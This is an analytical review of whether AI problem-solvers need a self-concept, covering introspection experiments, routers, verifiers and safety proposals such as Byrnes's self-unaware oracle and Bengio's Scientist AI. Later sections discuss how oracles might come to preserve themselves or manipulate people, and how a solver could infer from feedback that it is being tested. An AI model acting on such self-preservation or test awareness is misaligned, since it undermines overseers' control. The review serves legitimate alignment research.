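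General language models went much further in 2026, when they solved major open problems. One was how quickly matrices, which are grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The usual method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Mathematicians had long wanted to know how far that exponent could fall, and many expected the answer to be 2. On 24 November, OpenAI released a paper proving that it is exactly 9/4, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. When n is large, doubling it therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 with the usual one. OpenAI had already found the faster method by October, when Shpilka (2026) explained it and gave an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

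An unreleased language model wrote the November paper. Models of this kind have a concept of themselves, in that they can report being language models, so the proof doesn't show what a solver can do without one. It also isn't evidence that a self-concept helps, since the theorem is about matrices and a solver can have a self-concept without using it. The model may well have used narrower self-knowledge, for example to judge when an approach was getting nowhere, but nobody has shown that the proof depended on either kind of self-knowledge.

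A solver can also produce a result without anyone appreciating it. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same paper contained the answer to another old question, about how hard it is to check that all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The argument was just as valid before then, and recognising a result's importance takes knowledge of mathematics more than self-knowledge.

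### Models trained on text from before computers

Researchers could test whether a self-concept contributes to capability by training two similar models and giving only one of them the chance to learn what it is. The closest existing experiments use much weaker models than the ones that prove new theorems.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. A twin with the same design was trained on the modern web using the same amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and number tasks, but worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. Bad scans may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models learned only 30% as efficiently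 from machine-read old books as from human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning of the machine-read text raised this to 70%.

Models trained on old text are also at a disadvantage because test questions use modern English. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote a test of common sense in old-fashioned prose. The modern model Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's rose from 51.2% to 52.3%. But on hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, Qwen3-4B scored 51.6%, talkie 35.6%, and Luo and colleagues' own model, trained on text up to 1913, 27.9%.

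Talkie can learn a little programming from examples. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A developer later trained it on 100,000 modern records of software repair. It then fixed an average of 20 out of 446 real software problems, according to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* page. Its modern twin fixed about 26 after similar training, based on the success rate on Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page. That difference could be due to chance. The best models solve about 97% of the benchmark these problems came from, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Since Talkie and its twin both fail at nearly all of these problems, comparing them can't show what success at the highest level requires.

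Talkie may also have the wrong kind of self-concept. It could represent itself as a person living in 1930, because old letters, diaries and novels are full of people writing about themselves. Training on old text wouldn't prevent it from having internal signals of uncertainty. Talkie also picked up some modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this training. Because the filtering was imperfect, talkie knows some details about the United Nations, which was founded in 1945. It may also have learned something about AI agents from the software records.

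### Models trained without writing about AI

Filtering modern text makes for a fairer comparison. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 6.9 billion weights, one on complete web text and the other on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Their filter flagged general writing about AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. They replaced the flagged text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with more of the remaining text. They then gave both models the same training to become chat assistants.

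The filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven tests of capability and the unfiltered one 0.49. They scored the same on general knowledge (0.53) and school mathematics (0.35). The largest difference was on a test about the letters in words, where the filtered model scored 0.28 and the unfiltered one 0.33. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat each training run, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Filtering had a larger effect on behaviour. Before chat training, the filtered model chose the harmful option in one set of scenarios 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one.

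This is the best evidence so far that a model doesn't need most of what people have written about AI. But the filter was designed to keep basic knowledge about AI, and the chat training included more than two million example conversations, so the filtered model had many chances to learn that it was an assistant. It could also still learn to predict its own answers and track its own uncertainty, which seem to be the kinds of self-knowledge most useful for reasoning.

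A stronger test would use a much larger filtered model, skip the chat training, and reward the model for proofs that a checking program accepts. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text. They think this is enough to match the original ChatGPT, but the model would still be far behind today's best. Filtered modern text is more promising because removing most discussion of AI leaves about 90% of the data. But a model capable enough to make the test interesting might work out what it is from the remaining text.

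## Is monitoring one's own processing the same as having a concept of oneself?

Monitoring one's own processing is different from having a concept of oneself. A system can use a signal of its own uncertainty without representing the uncertainty as its own. It needs a concept of itself, or something that does the same job, when it learns a fact about a particular thing and has to realise that it is itself that thing.

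An ordinary thermostat neither monitors its own processing nor has a concept of itself, because it responds only to the temperature of the room. If a thermostat has two sensors and switches the heating off when they disagree by five degrees, it monitors itself in a very simple way. A monkey that declines a hard test is also monitoring itself, though it may not know that it is doing so. A person who says "I am unsure" also represents the uncertainty as their own.

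### Monkeys that decline a test

Robert Hampton tested two monkeys in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001). A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test in which it had to pick that picture out of four. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test earned a less tasty pellet. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on those they were forced to take, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture. Because they chose before the four pictures appeared, they must have been guided by the state of their memory rather than by how hard the options looked.

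The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013) that monitoring one's own processing does not require thoughts about thoughts. On her account, animals and people can evaluate their thinking through feelings, such as the feeling that something comes to mind easily. A monkey can act on such a feeling without having a concept of memory.

Peter Carruthers is more sceptical. In 2008 he gave what *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) calls a first-order reinterpretation of the evidence from animals, in which the animal thinks only about the world. Suppose a monkey can say whether a pattern is dense or sparse, or decline to answer. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and declining 0.6. If the pattern looks 55% likely to be dense, answering "dense" is worth 0.55 on average, so the monkey does better by declining. It can make this choice by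 estimating how likely the pattern is to be dense, without thinking about its own mind.

Hampton's experiment is harder to explain this way, because no pattern was in view when the monkeys chose. A defender of Carruthers could say that a monkey with a weak memory just has a weak expectation of getting the peanut. Either way, Proust and Carruthers agree that the monkey needs no thoughts about its own mind, and they disagree mostly about whether to call its behaviour metacognition. The behaviour counts as self-monitoring in the sense used here, because the monkey's choice varies with the state of its memory.

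### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the counter, until he realised that he was the shopper. Perry asks what changed. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but that didn't make him look in his own cart. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't have made him look either, unless he also believed "I am John Perry".

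Perry could have monitored his own thinking during the chase. He might have known exactly how sure he was that the shopper had turned left, for example, but he wouldn't have learned from that who the shopper was.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They have no more facts about the world to learn, so Lewis concludes that they lack a different kind of knowledge, in which someone ascribes a property to himself. Without it, a god who wanted the thunderbolts to stop would not know whether he was the one who could stop them.

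A solver could be in the same position. Its world model might contain a complete and accurate description of the solver, including its hardware, but nothing that identifies this as a description of itself.

### Acting without thinking "I"

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that these cases reveal anything special about the first person. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical* argues that Perry shows only that replacing "I" with another term can spoil an explanation of an action. Replacing a name can do the same, since someone who wants Superman's help may walk past Clark Kent without knowing he is Superman.

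The main example in Cappelen and Dever's *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) is François, who ducks under a table because a gunman is about to shoot him. The usual explanation includes the belief "I am in danger". Cappelen and Dever think an impersonal explanation is just as good: François believes that François is in danger, wants François to be safe, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks.

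The obvious problem is that a bystander, Anais, might have the same beliefs and desire as François but run for help instead of ducking. Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. François's ducking is in his inventory and not in hers, so the same attitudes lead to different behaviour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes an objection from Stephan Torre. If Anais had a magical power to make François duck but didn't know it, she presumably wouldn't use it. So an action must be available to the agent, and she must also believe that it is one of her own. An example from Cappelen and Dever suggests a reply. Semiramis is a demigod who can make some things happen just by intending them. Electric shocks and rewards could train her to intend only what she can bring about, without giving her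 any beliefs about her limits.

The example of a robot makes this reply more convincing. A robot's commands reach its own motors because a cable connects them, so the robot doesn't have to believe that the motors are its own. But a cable wouldn't have helped Perry, because his information came as a description of a shopper, and he had to connect it with the cart he was pushing.

Ruth Millikan proposes that this connection needs only an "active self-name", a name for the person whose behaviour one knows how to control directly. A robot could have one in the form of a rule that applies anything it reads about "unit 7" to its own motors. Whether that rule amounts to a first-person thought depends partly on how "first-person thought" is defined. A reasoner in Perry's situation needs either such a rule or a first-person thought.

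### Knowing one's own reasons

Tyler Burge argues in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996) that one kind of reasoning, critical reasoning, requires self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes critical reasoning as reasoning while aware of one's reasons as reasons. Suppose a doctor diagnoses flu, then notices that her only reason is that her last three patients had it. To reject this reason, she has to know that she was relying on it. If her beliefs about her reasons were no better than guesses, reviewing her reasons wouldn't make her more rational. Burge thinks it does, and concludes that she must know what her reasons are.

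The self-knowledge Burge has in mind may be too limited to support critical reasoning. He relies partly on judgements that make themselves true, such as "I am now thinking that water is wet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* objects that such judgements don't protect a thinker from simple logical errors. For example, a man who thinks two women called Anna Lee are the same person might reason that Anna Lee is a surgeon and Anna Lee lives in Leeds, so a surgeon lives in Leeds. Knowing what he is thinking doesn't help him notice that his premises are about different people.

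It also isn't clear that the doctor has to think of the reasons as *hers*. A colleague who read her notes could find the same flaw, just as DeepSeek's proof checker can find a gap in a proof without information about who wrote it. But only the doctor can change her own mind. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, puts this ability at the centre of his account. He holds that a self-conscious thinker can defend her claims, notice when they conflict, and withdraw one because it has turned out to be wrong. Someone asked whether she believes that a food truck is closed will usually check the truck rather than examine her own mind.

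Rousse doubts that a language model does the same when it revises an answer, since it may only be changing state in response to new input. But a program that finds and deletes a false step in its working has done much of what the doctor does. It can do this because the step is in its own memory, and it doesn't need to represent that fact.

A dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why reasoning can't always depend on beliefs about one's own reasoning. The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion Z:

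- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on forever.

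If every inference required a belief such as "I accept A and B, and they entitle me to conclude Z", then getting from that belief to Z would be another inference, which would require another belief about oneself, so no inference could begin. A reasoner must therefore make some inferences by moving directly from premises to conclusion, as a calculator does.

Burge can accept this, because he claims only that a critical reasoner must normally be able to review her reasons and must sometimes do so. The regress does refute the more extreme view that every step of reasoning needs an explicit belief about oneself.

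### How a model can refuse without introspection

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes how a chatbot can say it doesn't know who someone is through a simpler mechanism than the introspection its answer suggests. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active when a model read a name it could recall facts about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. Changing these features could make the model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent facts about names it didn't.

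The researchers found the features in a model without chat training, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. They also found that the features disrupt the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

A model could say it doesn't know something without representing who lacks the knowledge. An unfamiliar name could activate a feature that interferes with recall and makes a refusal more likely, leading the model to write "I don't know who that is". It may have learned the word "I" from examples of how assistants refuse.

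The researchers suggest that these features might be self-knowledge, since they represent what the model can do. That is reasonable in a narrow sense, because another model might recognise different names. But the features only roughly indicate whether the model can answer a question. For example, a question about a famous footballer's shoe size contains a familiar name, but the model may still be unable to answer it.

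### Injecting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to test introspection more directly by changing the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models and asking whether they noticed. To find the pattern of activity for "dust", he recorded a model's activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly.

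Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain its success.

Most attempts failed. In one case, after Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected its words without leading to a correct report. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

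Another of his experiments comes closer to testing for a self-concept. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model was distinguishing its own actions from someone else's, apparently by consulting its earlier activity. But it could have done this by checking whether the word matched that activity, which doesn't require a concept of itself.

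### What does the model detect?

Singh and colleagues point out that in the injection experiment, a model's state was unusual on exactly the trials in which Lindsey had altered it, so a model could succeed merely by detecting that something was odd. They added trials in which nobody altered the model's activity but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had roughly reproduced Claude's results in the original experiment. In the new trials, they often reported injected thoughts too. This alone isn't very damaging, because their only other option was to answer that nothing had happened, and a prompt that plants an obsession is arguably closer to an injection than to nothing. But the models also failed when they had a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing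 had happened. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used.

They want evidence that a model represents its own states *as* states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeds some threshold could be very accurate without representing its states that way. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough evidence, so they recommend also looking at the mechanism inside the model.

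Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three open models in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked each model to identify the position or report that there was no injection. The models identified the correct position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% expected from guessing among the positions. These figures overstate the models' general ability because the researchers kept only the concepts that worked best. In trials without an injection, the models still reported a position 11% to 37% of the time, a much higher false-alarm rate than Claude's.

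One small group of the network's attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, affected whether the model reported an injection, and another group affected which position it reported. When the researchers reset the first group, the model reported injections less often, even though the second group still carried the position. A model can therefore have information about a change in its own activity and fail to report it.

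Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just the injected concept put into words. Singh and colleagues define introspection more strictly. Both positions allow that these models monitor themselves, and neither set of experiments shows that they need a self-concept to do so.

Detecting a change is also easier than identifying it, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes in summarising earlier work. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, a study of models that can process images, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but correctly named only about 3%. Gemma-3-27B named 35% when shown a blank grey image, with false alarms in 0.3% of trials.

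Even Gemma easily confused thoughts with what it saw, often getting the content right but attributing it to the wrong source. When the image showed an object other than the injected one, its success rate fell from 35% to 3%. With a blank image and a stronger injection, it reported *seeing* the injected object about half the time. With a reworded prompt, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary pictures, such as "temptation" for an apple.

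### Acting on a signal

Ackerman avoids relying on what models say about themselves by testing whether they can use self-knowledge in games. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or lets the teammate answer, trying to maximize the team's score.

Suppose the teammate gets 60% right on every kind of question. The model gets 90% right on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, so it also averages 60%. If it answers the half it is good at and delegates the rest, the team gets 75% right. To do this, it has to compare a signal of its confidence with the teammate's record, which a simple program could do without a self-concept.

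The 17 models used such signals only weakly. After Ackerman controlled for how hard the questions looked, the correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its decision to answer never exceeded about 0.3. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models seldom delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, so part of the problem was a bias toward answering rather than a lack of information.

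The pattern of success across models was different in his Second Chance Game, a self-prediction test in which a model had to avoid repeating an answer it couldn't see. This suggests that judging one's confidence and predicting one's answer are separate skills. The game doesn't require much of a self-concept either. A model could work out its most likely answer in the usual way and then choose the next best. When models changed their answers, most tended to pick their earlier second choice.

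### When a reasoner has to identify itself

The tasks that do require a reasoner to identify itself involve information about several similar things, one of which is the reasoner.

| Task | What the reasoner needs |
|---|---|
| Decline a question it will probably get wrong | A signal of uncertainty |
| Recheck a step that conflicts with an earlier one | A signal of conflict |
| Use a report on the faults of many models | To know which model it is |
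| Do its share of work divided among copies | To know which copy it is |
| Close other programs but not itself | To know which program it is |

Suppose engineers publish a list of 50 models with one known fault each, and K-7's listed fault is confusing days with months. Checking a piece of work for one fault takes two minutes. If K-7 can identify itself as K-7, it can spend two minutes checking its dates. Otherwise it has to spend 100 minutes checking for every fault on the list, or ignore the list and risk the mistake. Its confidence might not help, because it could be as high for the dates it misreads as for the others. The engineers could add "check every date" to its instructions, but then they would be the ones matching K-7 to its fault.

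Like Lewis's gods, copies of a solver may not know which one they are. Suppose two copies receive 1,000 files and a note that copy A should process the odd-numbered ones and copy B the even-numbered ones. If neither knows which copy it is, each could toss a coin for every file to decide whether to process it. They would then both process about 250 of the same files and leave about 250 others unprocessed.

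These tasks require very little self-knowledge. A solver that knows only "I am copy A" can divide the files without knowing that it is a language model. But a label can lead to much more self-knowledge. If K-7 knows its name and can read about K-7 online, it can apply what it reads to itself, including how its developers trained and test it.

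## Can self-monitoring be moved out of the solver into a separate module?

Much of self-monitoring can be moved into separate programs. These can estimate how reliable a solver is, check its work, limit its effort and decide when to call for help, while the solver represents only the task. This works best when answers are easy to check. But some of these programs need information about the solver, so part of the self-model still exists outside the solver.

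Suppose an online shop's website sometimes charges customers twice, and the shop gives the bug to a system of this kind. An estimator checks past records and finds that the solver has fixed 60% of similar bugs. A budgeting program allows the solver 20 minutes. The solver reads the bug report and the code and writes a fix. A checker runs the project's tests and sends back the two that fail, and the solver revises its fix until every test passes. The estimator then finds that 85% of the solver's earlier fixes that passed their tests were right.

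Finally, a dispatcher weighs the remaining 15% chance of a mistake against the time a review would take, and calls an engineer to review the fix. The solver gets help without any information about its own weaknesses, unlike the programmer with the concurrency bug, who got help because she knew hers.

### Routers

Researchers have built many routers that send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) distinguishes two designs. One picks a model before either has answered. In the other, a cascade, the cheap model always answers first, and the expensive one takes over if that answer looks unreliable.

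Suppose an answer costs 1p from the cheap model and 20p from the expensive one, and 300 of 1,000 questions go to the expensive model. The first design costs £67 and the cascade £70, compared with £200 for using the expensive model every time. If the cascade judges reliability by checking whether five answers from the cheap model agree, it costs £110.

In return, a cascade can use information about the particular answer. It's unclear how much this helps, because *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found no earlier study that compared cascades with estimating difficulty from the question alone. Some of the cascades' success may come from recognising hard questions, which doesn't require monitoring the solver.

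Other designs monitor the solver more closely. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system that can switch to a stronger model while the weaker one is still writing, using a running estimate of whether the weaker one will succeed. Many cascades learn to make such estimates from answers labeled right or wrong. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) proposes a way to train a router without those labels, which would help on tasks where labeling is expensive.

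### MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether an outside router could control models better than they controlled themselves. Wang first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight areas, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and called an area weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. Wang then gave the models tasks with two parts, each from a different area, and let them answer each part or hand it over. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in a model's weak areas that it answered by itself and got wrong.

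| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| Model has no information about its scores | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| Outside router enforces a rule based on the scores | 0.143 |

Seeing the scores made no significant difference. Adding instructions did, although Wang's summary describes outside constraint as the only thing that worked.

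Part of the router's advantage comes from how the score is calculated, because handing a part over never counts as a failure, even if the helper gets it wrong. A router that handed over everything would score zero, the best possible score. In one of Wang's comparisons, his router scored zero by handing over every part in the weak areas. Routers that relied on the models' confidence handed over as many parts, about 48%, and scored around 0.3, but some of those parts were in strong areas, where failures don't affect the score.

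A fairer measure is the share of parts that the whole system gets right. Wang's router raised that share from 37.3% to 47.5% with a helper that was right only about half of the time. Because the helper was more accurate than the average model, handing over a random half of the parts would have raised the share to about 44%. Choosing which parts to hand over therefore added only about four of the ten points. The model would have succeeded alone on 38.7% of the tasks that the router gave to the helper.

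The router also depends on knowledge of the solver, since it uses the same scores that the models were given. The scores were useful when a program enforced them, so the models lacked the ability or tendency to act on them. Training might provide that. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes training models on worked examples of weighing their confidence against how bad a mistake would be. It also found that telling models how bad a mistake would be affected their decisions only if they reasoned at length first. Wang tested only one frontier proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may make better use of their scores.

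### Proof checkers and trained verifiers

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only one multiplication to check that 89 × 97 is right. With a proof checker such as Lean, the solver writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program needs no information about the solver and doesn't have to trust it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory of proof systems shows that a limited but reliable verifier can make surprisingly good use of advice from a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

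A solver can therefore do well with such a checker even if it can't recognise its own mistakes. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one right answer (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), which the checker will find. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the solver needs 230 attempts for the same 90% chance. The checker needs no model of the solver, but the program that sets the number of attempts still needs a rough estimate of the solver's ability.

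A proof checker can't verify that someone translated the problem into the formal language correctly, so it may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Software tests are weaker, because they cover only the cases that someone thought to test.

Where no exact test exists, a language model can act as the verifier. If the solver keeps trying until the verifier approves an answer, its final accuracy equals the share of approved answers that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares this share with the solver's original accuracy to measure how much a verifier helps. Models too often accepted wrong answers from themselves and from other models in the same family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a verifier in another family,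 which is a good reason to put the verifier in a separate module that uses a different model.

### Mistakes that the solver and checker share

Using a different model doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. Suppose a solver produces 1,000 bad drafts, and each of two judges misses 200 of them. If their mistakes are independent, about 40 drafts will get past both judges. If they share half of their mistakes, 100 will.

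*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. More accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors. This seems to conflict with the benefit of verifiers from other families, but these judges had a different task, which was to predict which response people would prefer. Models from every provider may have learned similar preferences.

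Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one.

Even a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and models built specifically to make decisions grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The cause could be shared training data, an overly literal reading of the criteria, or human graders who disagreed or followed unwritten conventions. In the last case, some of the "errors" may not be the judges' fault. It is hard to tell which of these is the cause when a task has no clear test.

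A verifier that accepts many wrong answers might share the solver's blind spots or might just be lenient. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the two, using questions about medical images. The test uses only answers known to be wrong, hides which model wrote them, and checks whether a verifier accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models'. The comparison adjusts for how often the verifier accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are.

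### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

If other modules do the monitoring, the solver might not need to know of its own existence. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a predictor, trained on something like the whole internet, whose world model doesn't mark anything as "me". It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, but wouldn't conclude that it was that project.

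People would question it in the third person. For example, they would have it calculate the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years, rather than ask how it would cure cancer. They could then read the scenario and try the treatment.

Byrnes argued that such a system wouldn't manipulate people or protect itself, because it wouldn't know that it was a calculation running in the physical world. The main danger he saw was that a scenario might leave out something important, such as that a cure also causes a plague, so he suggested asking follow-up questions about side effects. He also thought the system could compete with other kinds of AI, and could even help improve itself if people showed it a description of its design and asked how scientists might make that type of system better.

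He acknowledged that the proposal seemed incompatible with reinforcement learning, but doubted that powerful AI would need reinforcement learning. That view looks less plausible now that developers use it to train reasoning models, so giving it up would probably be a bigger sacrifice than it seemed in 2019.

Byrnes withdrew two of his examples after other researchers commented. He had claimed that any deterministic computation was self-unaware, because its result doesn't depend on where it runs. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can be deterministic too. Byrnes's other example was an ideal predictor that searches for the program that best predicts the internet. He later conceded that this program might have a concept of itself.

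Shah agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe in the way Byrnes described, but said nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system would be one. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes added that removing a system's concept of itself is hard and may make the system perform worse. Censoring the training data might not remove the concept, since a system might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

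Shah also argued that a system can often predict the world better if its model of the world includes its own influence. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an oracle forecasts a traffic jam there. The oracle will predict too many jams unless it accounts for this effect. Accounting for it lets the oracle look for a forecast that stays correct after people read it, like the student's correct forecast of a 60% score.

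However, the oracle doesn't have to recognize the forecast as its own. A separate program could query it about what the traffic would be like if "the oracle in Mexico" published a 50% chance of a jam, then try other numbers until it found a forecast that would come true. Byrnes expected his system to learn about the famous oracle in this way, from news stories and perhaps from its source code. So Shah's point about prediction is less damaging than his point that nobody knows how to build such a system.

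Another reader challenged the claim that self-unaware systems are safe, arguing that evolution has no concept of itself but still produces things that preserve themselves. Oracles could similarly come to preserve themselves if developers kept choosing the versions whose answers happened to make people rely on them more.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a similar system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories that explain the data. Another averages over the theories to estimate the probability of any answer, and remembers nothing between questions. The system is meant to have "no built-in situational awareness" and no lasting goals. They concede that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Feeding in new observations could then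 give it situational awareness.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, has since developed the design. In the version that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, a generator can propose any explanation or argument, including misleading ones, because a neutral estimator evaluates them. A mathematician and a proof checker divide the work in the same way, but the estimator is a trained network and can make mistakes.

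*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator, called the Predictor, surrounded by ordinary code that decides which answers to release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The code then obtains an estimate of how likely releasing this number is to lead to harm, compared with releasing nothing. If that estimate is 30%, the system withholds the number.

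The Predictor can therefore forecast the effects of its own answers. Its safety should come from having no stake in those effects, not from being ignorant of itself. Training rewards the Predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for what happens after people read its predictions. Developers also aren't allowed to choose between versions based on how well they did after release, which is meant to prevent the kind of selection that the comparison with evolution suggests. The training data records most text as a fact about who wrote what, so that the Predictor learns to explain people's goals and opinions without imitating them.

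Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks among random starting networks that fit the data equally well, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and nothing in training rewards those errors. They haven't measured either number, so the result depends on these arguments.

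The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the same mathematics could be used to train an agent with similar guarantees. Wiblin, who interviewed him, notes that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

### Does the whole system have a self-model?

Whether the shop's system has a self-model depends on whether the solver counts as part of the system, as with SATzilla, the program that chooses among logic solvers. If the solver does count, the system has a self-model, because it uses the 60% and 85% to control itself. It doesn't need a self-concept, because its record could just list the solver as "solver 3".

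The location of the self-model still matters, because developers can read and correct a table of success rates much more easily than knowledge spread across billions of weights. A separate predictor can also be accurate, as Xiao and colleagues found with a small model trained on other models' results. But someone has to update the record when the solver changes. The whole system can also be dangerous even if the solver has no self-model, because a system with goals, tools and an accurate record of its abilities may be as capable an agent as a single model with the same knowledge.

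### What the solver can learn from feedback

A solver can learn a lot about its situation from feedback. If the checker's message is "your fix failed two tests and you have eight minutes left", the solver can infer that it wrote the fix, that something is testing it, and that its time is limited. A solver that has read about AI coding agents could probably work out the rest. This is consistent with Byrnes's argument, which Lewis's example of the two gods supports, that no amount of third-person information can give a system a first-person perspective, because a message containing the words "your fix" isn't third-person information.

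Developers could reword it as "a fix for this bug fails these two tests" and send it to a fresh copy of the solver. The copy would have to read the code again and wouldn't have any ideas the first solver hadn't written down. It might also recognise the format, since it may have read that developers give AI systems bugs and failing tests this way.

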